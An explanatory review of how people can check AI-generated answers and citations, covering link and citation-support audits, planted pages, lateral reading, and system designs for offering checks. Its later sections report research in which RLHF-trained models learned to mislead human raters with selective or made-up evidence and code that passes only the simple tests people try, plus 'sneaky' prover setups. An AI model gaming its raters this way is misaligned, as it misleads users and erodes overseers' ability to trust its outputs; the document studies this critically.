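Someone who follows a link to check the clinic's Saturday hours can still end up with the wrong time. The link may be broken, or the page may not give the hours. The page may also be out of date or fraudulent. A reader who spends a few seconds on the page will notice only some of these problems.

| Failure | What the user sees | Does a quick look catch it? |
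|---|---|---|
| The link is dead or invented | An error page, or a home page instead of the record | Yes, but the claim may still be true |
| The page doesn't contain the claim | A real page with different Saturday hours, or none | Usually with a deep link, rarely on a long page |
| The page is wrong | "Saturday 9 to 1", left over from last year | No |
| The page is a plant | A convincing copy of the clinic's site with a false phone number | No |

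A cited page that is inaccurate or planted still agrees with the answer, so a user who checks it quickly will probably trust the answer more. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, sets out three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. The paper argues that ordinary citations often establish only that the source exists, and sometimes not even that.

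### Links that open nothing

Dead links were a serious problem in AI search in March 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. The task was easy, because pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article in the first three results. Several tools gave made-up links or cited copies of the article on other sites. Grok 3 did worst on links, with 154 of its 200 citations leading to error pages.

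*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten AI systems released in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers counted the links with no copy as invented, but a few may once have worked, because the archive misses some real pages.

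Two of the ten systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. About 16% of their links were dead, compared with 7% for the ordinary search assistants. In a second test of 168,021 links from three somewhat newer models, 8% were dead. The rate was highest for health links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 17%.

A user can infer little from a dead link about whether the claim is true. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had an archived copy, so the pages had existed and later moved or disappeared. Pasting the address into the Wayback Machine takes a few seconds and may bring up the page.

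Software can also find dead links before the user does. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell below 1%. This is a clear improvement, but the bad citations that remain will open real pages, so users can't spot them at a glance as they could a dead link.

### Pages that do not contain the claim

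In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to, and the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

The largest recent audit covers Google's AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. They used one AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and to compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. It found no support for 11% of them, or about one claim in nine:

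- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview had tickets for the Coachella festival on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that none of its sources named.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

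The true rate could be lower. The researchers did not read social media pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check, which made some accurate forecasts look unsupported.

However, the 11% may be too low for a user who opens only the page linked beside a sentence. The audit counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages, so the claim may not be on the one the user opens.

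Although 89% of claims had support, 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim that didn't. Audits that count answers therefore report much worse figures than audits that count claims in the same text.

Medical answers show the same gap. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Across all seven models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. The method, SourceCheckup, uses an AI to compare every statement with every source in the answer, and counts a statement as supported if any source supports it. In an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), this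 AI agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current assistants.

### Why the audits disagree

Two other audits of AI Overviews found far less support than Xu and colleagues did. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a study that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times* using short, difficult factual questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

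| Audit | Claims checked | Text each claim was compared with | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020, from trending searches | Every page the overview cited | 11% |
| Webb | 4,876, from factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175, from health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 43% |

The 43% is an estimate that corrects for mistakes by the checking software. The software found no support for 53% of the statements, but it was stricter than people were. The corrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%.

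The 43% is hard to compare with the spring audit, where health was the best topic, with support for 95% of claims. The spring figure comes from only 74 health overviews. The questions in the later audit averaged 44 words, far more than a typical search, and many described a patient's situation in detail. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

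In the September audit, overviews were also more likely to have no citations for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

The measured failure rate also depends on which text is checked. Google's links often open a page at a highlighted passage, and Oumi compared claims with those passages alone, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere on the page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the beginning of a cited passage can make the failure rate appear several times higher.

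An audit can also be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced to anything. After a reader asked about the numbers, those "phantom" citations were traced to references in the papers' source files, and the new version withdraws the result.

These differences make it hard to tell whether citation support has improved since 2023. The best comparison uses 158 questions that Oumi ran twice, in late 2025 and early 2026, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and had support for every claim fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small and Oumi sells checking software, but the results suggest that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily give users better links.

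### Research agents and news answers

A research agent has more chances to lose track of a source because one component reads web pages, another turns the results into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source agents on 20 research tasks, comparing sentences from each component with the material that component had received.

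Components that summarised a single page made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. Most other components made mistakes much more often. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that wrote notes made mistakes in 71% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. These mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as invented facts. The percentages are not error rates for the finished reports, since a report uses only some of the notes.

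The orchestrator caused about 85% of the citation errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. In about 70% of those, it had material that supported the sentence but mishandled the citations. A reader who opened the link would not find the claim and might think it was made up, even though the real source was in the agent's notes. An AI model made these judgments and matched human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

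Partial support is another common problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three models unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers. About 37% of the papers supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. When a different AI judged the citations, the unsupported share was 11%. Partial support is the hardest to catch with a quick look because the paper covers the right topic and uses many of the right words. For example, it may report an effect in mice that the answer claims for people.

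The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes the largest audit of AI answers about news, in which journalists at public broadcasters, rather than software, judged more than 3,000 answers. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. The audit dates from 2025 and its 31% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with the 11% for AI Overviews, which is a share of claims.

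### Citations added after the claim

A link seems to show where the AI got its information, but a system that writes first and looks for sources afterwards may have got it somewhere else. It might write from its training that a clinic closes at one, search for a page with that time, and link to the page it finds.

This can also happen when a model inserts citations while writing, the other approach that *C²-Cite* (2026) describes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Neat citations are therefore poor evidence that the model used the pages.

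In their health audit, Agnoli and colleagues found, oddly, that overviews whose claims had more support were no more accurate, and that overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. They suggest that Google's system may similarly write first and look for sources later. It may also rely mainly on what the model learned in training, or the pages may be poor. The audit doesn't show which of these explains the result.

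A user who only wants to know when the clinic closes has little reason to care how the AI came to cite the clinic's own page. If the page gives one o'clock, that is good evidence either way. It may be slightly better evidence if the model answered from memory, because the page then provides partly separate confirmation. It is only partly separate because the model may have read the same page in training.

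Searching for support after making a claim matters more when many pages discuss the question and some are wrong, because the search is more likely to find the pages that agree. Suppose 10% of an assistant's claims are wrong, and it can find a supporting page for 95% of its true claims. If a neutral search finds a supporting page for 10% of the false claims, a claim with a supporting page has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If a search for agreement finds one for 40% of the false claims, the chance is about 4.5%. The user sees the same link and matching sentence in both cases.

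Oumi's figures show roughly how much a user can learn from checking whether the cited page supports a claim. About 8% of all the claims Oumi checked came from overviews that gave the wrong answer. The share was about 6% for supported claims and about 12% for unsupported ones. Finding the claim on the cited page should therefore reassure a user a little, and failing to find it should raise their suspicion by about half. But most unsupported claims came from overviews with the right answer. These shares are based on rounded numbers, and Oumi judged only whether the main answer was correct, so they don't count wrong details in overviews whose main answer was right.

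Researchers and lawyers have stronger reasons to care where a claim came from. They need a source they can cite, and they need to know what else to reconsider if that source turns out to be wrong.

### Testing the AI's reading or testing the page

A user who opens the page the AI read can catch a misreading but not an error in the page itself, because the answer and the check both rely on that page.

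Full Fact (2026), a UK fact-checking charity, asked several AI models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. A user who followed a link to a page making the false claim would have found that the page supported the AI's answer. Once Full Fact had published its article, a separate search could have found the correction.

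An official record is a more independent check if the organization that keeps it also decides the fact, as a clinic decides its own hours. The record can be out of date, but it is less likely to be wrong than a directory that copied it. Most questions have no such record. For example, no organization decides whether a supplement improves sleep, or whether a little-known institute is a neutral source on wages.

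For those questions, the best quick check is often to leave the page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford called this *lateral reading* in a study of how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 students judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site, and official-looking logos and domain names often fooled them. The fact-checkers glanced at it, then opened new tabs to look up what others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better-founded conclusions much faster.

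Their method is useful against planted pages because a deceiver controls everything on their own site but much less of what appears elsewhere. It also takes less work than it sounds, since the user looks up one organisation instead of assessing every argument on the page.

With an AI Overview, some of the material for lateral reading is already on the search page. In the health audit, the overviews did not cite 56% of the top five ordinary search results, so a user who scrolls down will usually find pages that the overview doesn't cite. These pages are often from government bodies or academic hospitals, which made up a smaller share of the overviews' citations than of the ordinary results.

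Several agreeing pages are weak evidence if they were copied from one another. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports a study in which a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of 19,154 pages cited by AI systems. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if three such pages repeat an error from the same model, reading all three is no better than reading one.

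Ordinary search results are not always safer than AI answers. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that chatbots can pass on deceptive sources. But *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on propaganda. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. Someone who typed that question into a search engine to check a chatbot's answer could have ended up worse informed. Searching for who shelled the monastery would be a fairer test, because it doesn't assume Ukraine did it.

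### A false customer-service number

In August 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a man who searched Google for a cruise line's customer-service number. The AI Overview gave him a number that scammers had put online as the cruise line's own. He called it, and the person who answered seemed to know the business and took his card details. The man later found fraudulent charges on his card.

In this case, the AI correctly read a planted page. The link worked and the page contained the number, so a user who opened it would have found an exact match. The answer would also have passed an audit of citation support.

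A user who went to the cruise line's own contact page without following the answer's links would have seen a different number. Searching for the number might also have helped, because it was falsely listed as the helpline of other cruise companies too. That takes more judgment, though, since a search can also return more of the planted pages.

A number that differs from the one on the contact page wouldn't prove fraud, because large companies often have separate numbers for sales, refunds and different countries. The caller can use the number on the contact page without working out whether the one in the answer is fraudulent.

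## How can a system be built to offer the right check?

To help a user catch an error like the false customer-service number, a system would have to compare the possible checks on a claim and offer the most useful one. It could do this in five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Estimate how likely each claim is to be wrong and how much harm that would do.
3. List the checks available for the riskiest claims and discard any that don't work.
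4. Estimate what each remaining check costs and how likely it is to reveal an error.
5. Show the check that avoids the most expected loss after subtracting its cost, or show none if every check costs more than it saves.

No published system appears to carry out all five steps. The procedure combines methods that researchers have mostly built and tested separately, so no experiment shows how well they would work together.

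### From an answer to a list of checks

PaperTrail, the tool that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested on NASA researchers, already does the first step. It uses a language model to break research papers into claims that each make one point, stay faithful to the text, make sense out of context and can be checked against evidence. Under these rules, "It opens from nine to one" has to become "The Mill Road clinic opens from nine to one on Saturdays", because a reader can't check the opening hours without knowing the place and the day.

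A system can estimate the chance of error from the probability the model gave to each claim, as the car-buying experiment did when it marked numbers in red. It could also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or use past error rates for claims of the same type. Harm is harder to estimate because it depends on what the user plans to do. Asking the user would take time on every answer, so it is more practical to set default values by topic, with a much higher value for a drug dose than for a film's running time. If much of the answer depends on one claim, such as the district in a voter guide, the harm estimate for that claim should include the harm from every part of the answer that would be wrong if the claim were wrong.

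Software can test the checks before a user sees them, for example by opening each link and searching the page for the clinic's Saturday closing time. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies simple error-detecting tests as a training signal, points out that a failure is much more reliable than a pass, because such tests cover only some of the conditions a right answer must meet. The system can therefore drop a link to a page that never mentions Saturday, but a matching closing time doesn't justify a green tick beside the claim, because the page may be out of date.

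Designers can use usage logs to measure how long each check takes, and tests with planted errors to measure how well it distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones. A new product won't have this data, so its designers will have to start with rough estimates of both for each kind of claim.

### Choosing between three checks

Suppose the assistant gives the clinic's address as 14 Mill Road and its Saturday hours as nine to one. The system estimates a 1% chance that the address is wrong and a 5% chance that the hours are wrong, and assumes that at most one of them is wrong. Either mistake would waste a £60 trip. The user's time is worth £15 an hour, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore.

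| Check | What it tests | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map pin, 10 seconds | Address | 1% × 90% × £60 = £0.54 | £0.04 | £0.50 |
| Saturday row of the hours page, 20 seconds | Hours | 5% × 90% × £60 = £2.70 | £0.08 | £2.62 |
| Phone call, 4 minutes | Both | 6% × 98% × £60 = £3.53 | £1.00 | £2.53 |

The system should show the link to the hours page. A call would reveal more errors, but not enough to justify the extra time. If the user opens the page and the hours match, the chance that the hours are wrong drops to about 0.5%. A call would then avoid only about 90p of expected loss, which is less than it costs. The map pin would still be worth using, so the system could offer it next.

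The ranking of the checks depends on the stakes. If a wasted trip would cost £120, calling would have a higher net benefit (£6.06) than opening the hours page (£5.32). But a check helps only the users who carry it out. If 20% of users would open the link and 5% would call, showing the link would be worth about £1.06 per answer and suggesting the call about 30p. The system may therefore do better to show everyone the link, even when calling would help a diligent user more.

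The choice also depends on the estimates. If the system wrongly put the chance of an error in the hours at 1%, the hours page would score 46p. The system would then show the pin, which is worth 50p, instead of the hours page, which is actually worth £2.62. A model that is confident about its mistakes could cause this often, which is a reason to use measured error rates for each type of claim as well as the model's own confidence.

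### Filling in values from a record

A system can also create the check while it writes the answer. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method for answers based on a table or other structured data. Wherever the model would write a value, it instead writes the name of the field that holds it. For the clinic, it might write "closes at" followed by a placeholder for the Saturday closing time. Software then fills in the value and links it to its source cell, which users can see by hovering over the value. Placeholders can also contain sums, such as adding two quarter scores to get a basketball team's half-time total.

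The model can't miscopy a value this way, but it can pick the wrong field. To see how often that happens, three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games. More than 99% were right with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they instead added the links afterwards, by searching the finished text for each value in the table, only 35% to 46% were right. A basketball table contains many identical numbers, and a search for "10" doesn't distinguish ten points from ten rebounds.

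In a user test, 60 people each judged whether four game summaries matched the statistics. Two summaries had SymGen's links and two were plain text. The researchers planted an error in half of the summaries, on average, by replacing one reference with another whose value was within two of the original. People took about 20% less time on average to judge a summary with links. They also found the task easier and felt slightly more confident. They were equally likely to find errors with or without the links.

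This is good evidence that precise links save time. The evidence that they don't affect accuracy is weak, because each version had only about 60 summaries with errors and the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The test also can't show whether links lead more people to check, because everyone had to check as part of the task. In ordinary use, a 20% time saving might matter more by leading people to check who otherwise wouldn't.

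According to MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, SymGen works only with tabular data, and a user may not notice when the model cites the wrong variable. The words around a value can also be wrong, since "won by 12" and "lost by 12" could use the same field. The interface leaves such words unhighlighted to show users what else needs checking. But people may take the lack of a highlight as a sign that nothing is wrong, as may have happened with the shaded words in the medical experiment.

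### Exact quotations

Most sources are text rather than tables, so a system needs another way to connect a claim to its evidence. One method is to have the model copy a short passage and name the document it came from. Software then searches that document for an exact match, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation marks. If it finds none, it can prompt the model to try again or remove the quotation.

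A stricter method prevents the model from writing a false quotation. GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022, allowed the model to continue a quotation only with words that came next in a passage of the source. A third option is to number the sentences in a document and have the model give only the numbers, so that software can copy the text. All of these methods ensure that the quoted words are in the source, but the system still has to test whether they support the claim.

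Model providers now offer developers parts of such a system. Anthropic's Citations feature, launched in January 2025, divides a supplied document into sentences and returns the cited text with its position, so an app can open the document at the cited passage. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's web search tools marked which part of an answer each source was cited for and gave the page's address, but an app still had to find the relevant passage on the page.

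Some tools accept near matches. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, which extracts data from scientific papers into a table. It compares each cell with the paper, shows how closely the words match, and can display the three most relevant paragraphs with the matching words in bold. Near matching helps when the PDF has garbled characters, but it can hide a serious error. "Open Saturday 9 to 1" and "Open Saturday 9 to 4" share 19 of their 20 characters, so they would typically score 95%. A system should therefore require exact matches for numbers, names and words such as "not", even if it is lenient about the rest.

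When a user corrects the data from one paper, SCILIRE can also use the corrected version as an example when it reads a similar paper. In a project on environmental data, the share of values that the user changed fell from 35% to 3% between the first and last trial batches, and the time per paper fell from 13 minutes to 3. But in a project on drug trials, the user changed more values in the last batch (25%) than in the first (12%). The batches contained different papers, so these figures don't show how much the corrections helped. Still, a system could use its users' corrections as evidence about which of its claims tend to be wrong.

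### Links that open at a passage

Once a system has found the exact words, it can often link straight to them. Modern browsers support *text fragments*, which are instructions at the end of a web address for the browser to scroll to particular words and highlight them. If the same words appear several times, the link can include the text just before or after the right passage. Chrome has supported these links since 2020, and Safari and Firefox added support later. The publisher doesn't have to change the page.

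These links break easily. The browser won't find the words if the publisher has edited them, if the page requires a login, or if the model has paraphrased the passage. It may also miss text that a site loads late, and a site can block this kind of scrolling. When the browser finds no match, it opens the page at the top without a warning, so the user may not realise that the link was meant to lead to a particular passage.

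Suppose the system builds a link to the clinic's page from the words "9 to 1", and the clinic later changes its Saturday hours to "9 to 12". The browser can't find the old words, so it opens the page at the top and the user has to find the Saturday row alone, just when the check is most needed. A link built from the word "Saturday" would still take the user to the new hours. Links should use words that name the fact, such as a row label or heading, because those are less likely to change than the value.

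An app could also save a copy of the page when it writes the answer, which would help a user catch places where the app misread the page, even if the page has since changed. For hours and deadlines, though, the live page is the better check because it can also show that the answer is out of date.

### Training a model to cite its evidence

Developers first rewarded models for answers supported by sources in the early 2020s. OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, searched the web through a text-only browser, saved passages and wrote an answer that cited them. Human raters compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers they preferred. The raters could use the saved passages to judge accuracy without doing their own research. In 56% of comparisons, they preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task.

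DeepMind trained GopherCite in a similar way but asked raters directly whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Raters answered yes to both for 80% of its answers to questions people had typed into Google, and for 67% of its answers to harder questions from Reddit. Allowing the model to decline about a third of the questions raised those figures to about 90% and 80%. DeepMind warned that a supported answer could still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

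Human ratings like these are expensive. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to score citations without them. SelfCite removes the cited sentences from the source and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. It also tests whether the model would still write the statement if it had only the cited sentences. Adding these two measures gives

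reward = log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

Suppose the model would write "The clinic closes at one" with probability 0.4 given only the cited row, and 0.01 given only the rest of the page. The reward is log(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. If the system had cited the parking information instead, the two probabilities would roughly swap and the reward would be about −3.7.

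The researchers used this score to choose the best of up to ten possible citations for each statement, then trained the model to prefer the chosen ones. Together, the two methods raised the model's citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. The citation score combines how well the cited sentences support each statement with how many of them are relevant. GPT-4o did the scoring, and no users took part, so the result doesn't show that people found more errors.

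The model could also have learned to cite more text instead of better text, because the chosen citations in its training tended to be slightly longer. To discourage this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Citations in the best version were still about 13% longer than before. A user would have a little more to read each time, which the score doesn't measure directly.

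SelfCite rewards a model for citing the text that led to its statement, whether or not the statement is true. If the model mistakes a table's Friday row for the Saturday row, the highest-scoring citation may be the Friday row. This helps users catch misreadings, because the citation links to the text the model misread.

### Training a model to write solutions that others can follow

Citations don't help much with a long calculation, where the user has to follow the reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The verifier predicted whether each solution was right.

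The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mix that included the new solutions, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder for the sneaky prover to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became clearer.

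In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors also judged solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. When training had rewarded only right answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the model's original solutions. With the prover-verifier method, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the original solutions, so the method prevented most of the harm from training only for right answers but didn't make solutions easier to check than before.

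With this method, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when the researchers rewarded right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original figures at 60% of problems solved for the clearer model and 80% for the other. By those figures, the clearer model makes twice as many mistakes, so a user may be worse off with it unless its clearer solutions help people catch enough of the extra ones.

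Kim and Lee tried to avoid this trade-off by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, keeping the same answer. In a test with small models, the solver alone got 57.0% of problems right and the pair got 56.9%. A single model they trained with a method similar to the original got 22.3%. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately.

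Separating the two jobs also creates a problem when the solver is wrong, because the second model then has to write the clearest possible case for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee's theory deals with this by assuming a verifier that learns to reject every wrong solution, however persuasive, but a person with 45 seconds to spare won't meet that standard.

### Rewarding correct human decisions

A more direct method is to reward a model when people make the right decision after reading what it wrote. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way to help people tell AI-written texts from human ones. The model wrote short hints beginning "Look for", which pointed to features of the text and left the decision to the reader. These hints are close to a suggested check, though readers applied them to the text itself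 and had no outside evidence.

The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who used hints from leading models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They did worst on AI-written texts, recognising 41.2% of them. One reason was that the hints tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who had written the text.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator that predicted how likely a reader was to decide correctly after seeing a given hint. They then rewarded a model for hints with a high predicted chance of success, with a penalty for length as a rough measure of reading effort. In a new randomised experiment, people who saw the resulting hints were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points higher than the other groups, one of which saw hints from a model trained on human preferences. On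 a second task, identifying a political speaker's party, accuracy reached 61.7%, more than 10 points above a version that used only prompting.

Of the published training methods, this one comes closest to what a designer of checks would want, because it rewards hints for what people conclude rather than for how much they like the hint. But people were still wrong more than a third of the time. When two hints for the same text led to different results, the simulator picked the better one only somewhat more often than chance. A model trained against such a simulator could learn to exploit its mistakes. The gain in the new experiment with real people is therefore important evidence that this model did more than exploit them.

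To adapt the method to the clinic example, a developer would collect right and wrong answers about opening hours, offer people different checks and record whether they accepted the wrong answers. The model would then learn which check to offer. Its options would need to include outside evidence, such as the hours page, because better hints about the answer's wording would reveal little about when the clinic closes.

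### When a model learns to look checkable

Rewarding a model for answers that seem easy to check could make its answers worse. If raters approve an answer because it has neat steps and several links, the model can earn the reward by adding steps and links to wrong answers too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could not verify an AI's solutions. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

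Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can cause this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Before RLHF, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers in one version of the test and 46.7% in another. Afterwards, they accepted 65.1% and 70.2%, although the model had barely improved at the task. It had learned to support wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence.

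Programmers in a pilot study had usually tested AI-written code with two or three simple examples. In the paper's second experiment, the researchers therefore rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests people were likely to try but failed others, and its code became harder to read. The share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. A check that works well can therefore become much less reliable once a model is rewarded for passing it.

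*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) raises a serious objection to this evidence. It reports that, in the code, the model that gave out rewards in the passage task never saw the passages, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model in training saw such short extracts that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. Since it could hardly learn to be right, the main way left to earn a reward was to learn to be persuasive.

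When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the passage task and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose without better answers. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task. In the original programming task, about 30% of the problems had also been cut short, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but the objection helps show that training rewards persuasion when whatever gives the reward can't see the evidence. A rater who judges a cited answer without opening the source is in much the same position.

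Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well explanations helped AI raters tell right answers from wrong ones. They followed two small models through training. In one case, after preference training, the score on wrong maths answers that were already hard to spot fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to produce explanations that were less useful for judging their answers, mainly because their errors were harder to see. The AI raters showed moderate agreement with 19 students, so these results are indirect evidence about people.

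### Scoring the errors people catch

The obvious safeguard is to reward a model for the errors people catch on answers with known faults, instead of for approval. The score also has to count right answers that people reject, or a model could do well by making everything look doubtful. An invented example shows how the choice of score matters. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and a new style of explanation makes people readier to accept all of them:

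| Measure | Old explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 76% | 91.5% |
| Judgments that are correct | 78% | 89.5% |
| Average accuracy on right and wrong answers | 70% | 67.5% |

The new explanation scores higher on approval and on correct judgments, even though people miss 50% more errors with it. Only the measure in the last row, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, ranks it lower. Zhu and colleagues use a similar score. They first record whether a rater could judge the answer without the explanation, which divides both right and wrong answers into easy and hard ones, and then average accuracy over the four groups. A rater who accepted everything would score 0.5, however accurate the model was.

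Giving missed errors and rejections of correct answers equal weight won't suit every product. In the example, the new explanation leads to two more missed errors per 100 answers but prevents 13.5 rejections of correct ones. It is worse only if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. The reward should therefore weight each kind of mistake by its actual harm where a developer can estimate it.

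The faults also need to vary. If a developer always plants the same kind of error, such as a swapped number, the model may learn to offer checks that reveal little else. The sneaky prover could be one way to keep producing new faults, since it has to produce a different kind of error whenever the verifier learns to catch the last one. A developer should also add mistakes that models have made in real use, and keep some types of fault out of training for a final test with people.

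Zhu and colleagues also found that adding new information to explanations helped raters catch errors. For maths, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and mentioned any disagreement. For factual questions, the researchers added results from outside fact-checking. Changing only the presentation, either by rewriting explanations in a different style or by wording them to reflect the model's confidence, did not help raters catch errors or improve the researchers' score. These results support giving users a way to reach evidence that the answer doesn't already contain, such as the clinic's own hours page, instead of a better-written explanation of why the clinic must close at one.
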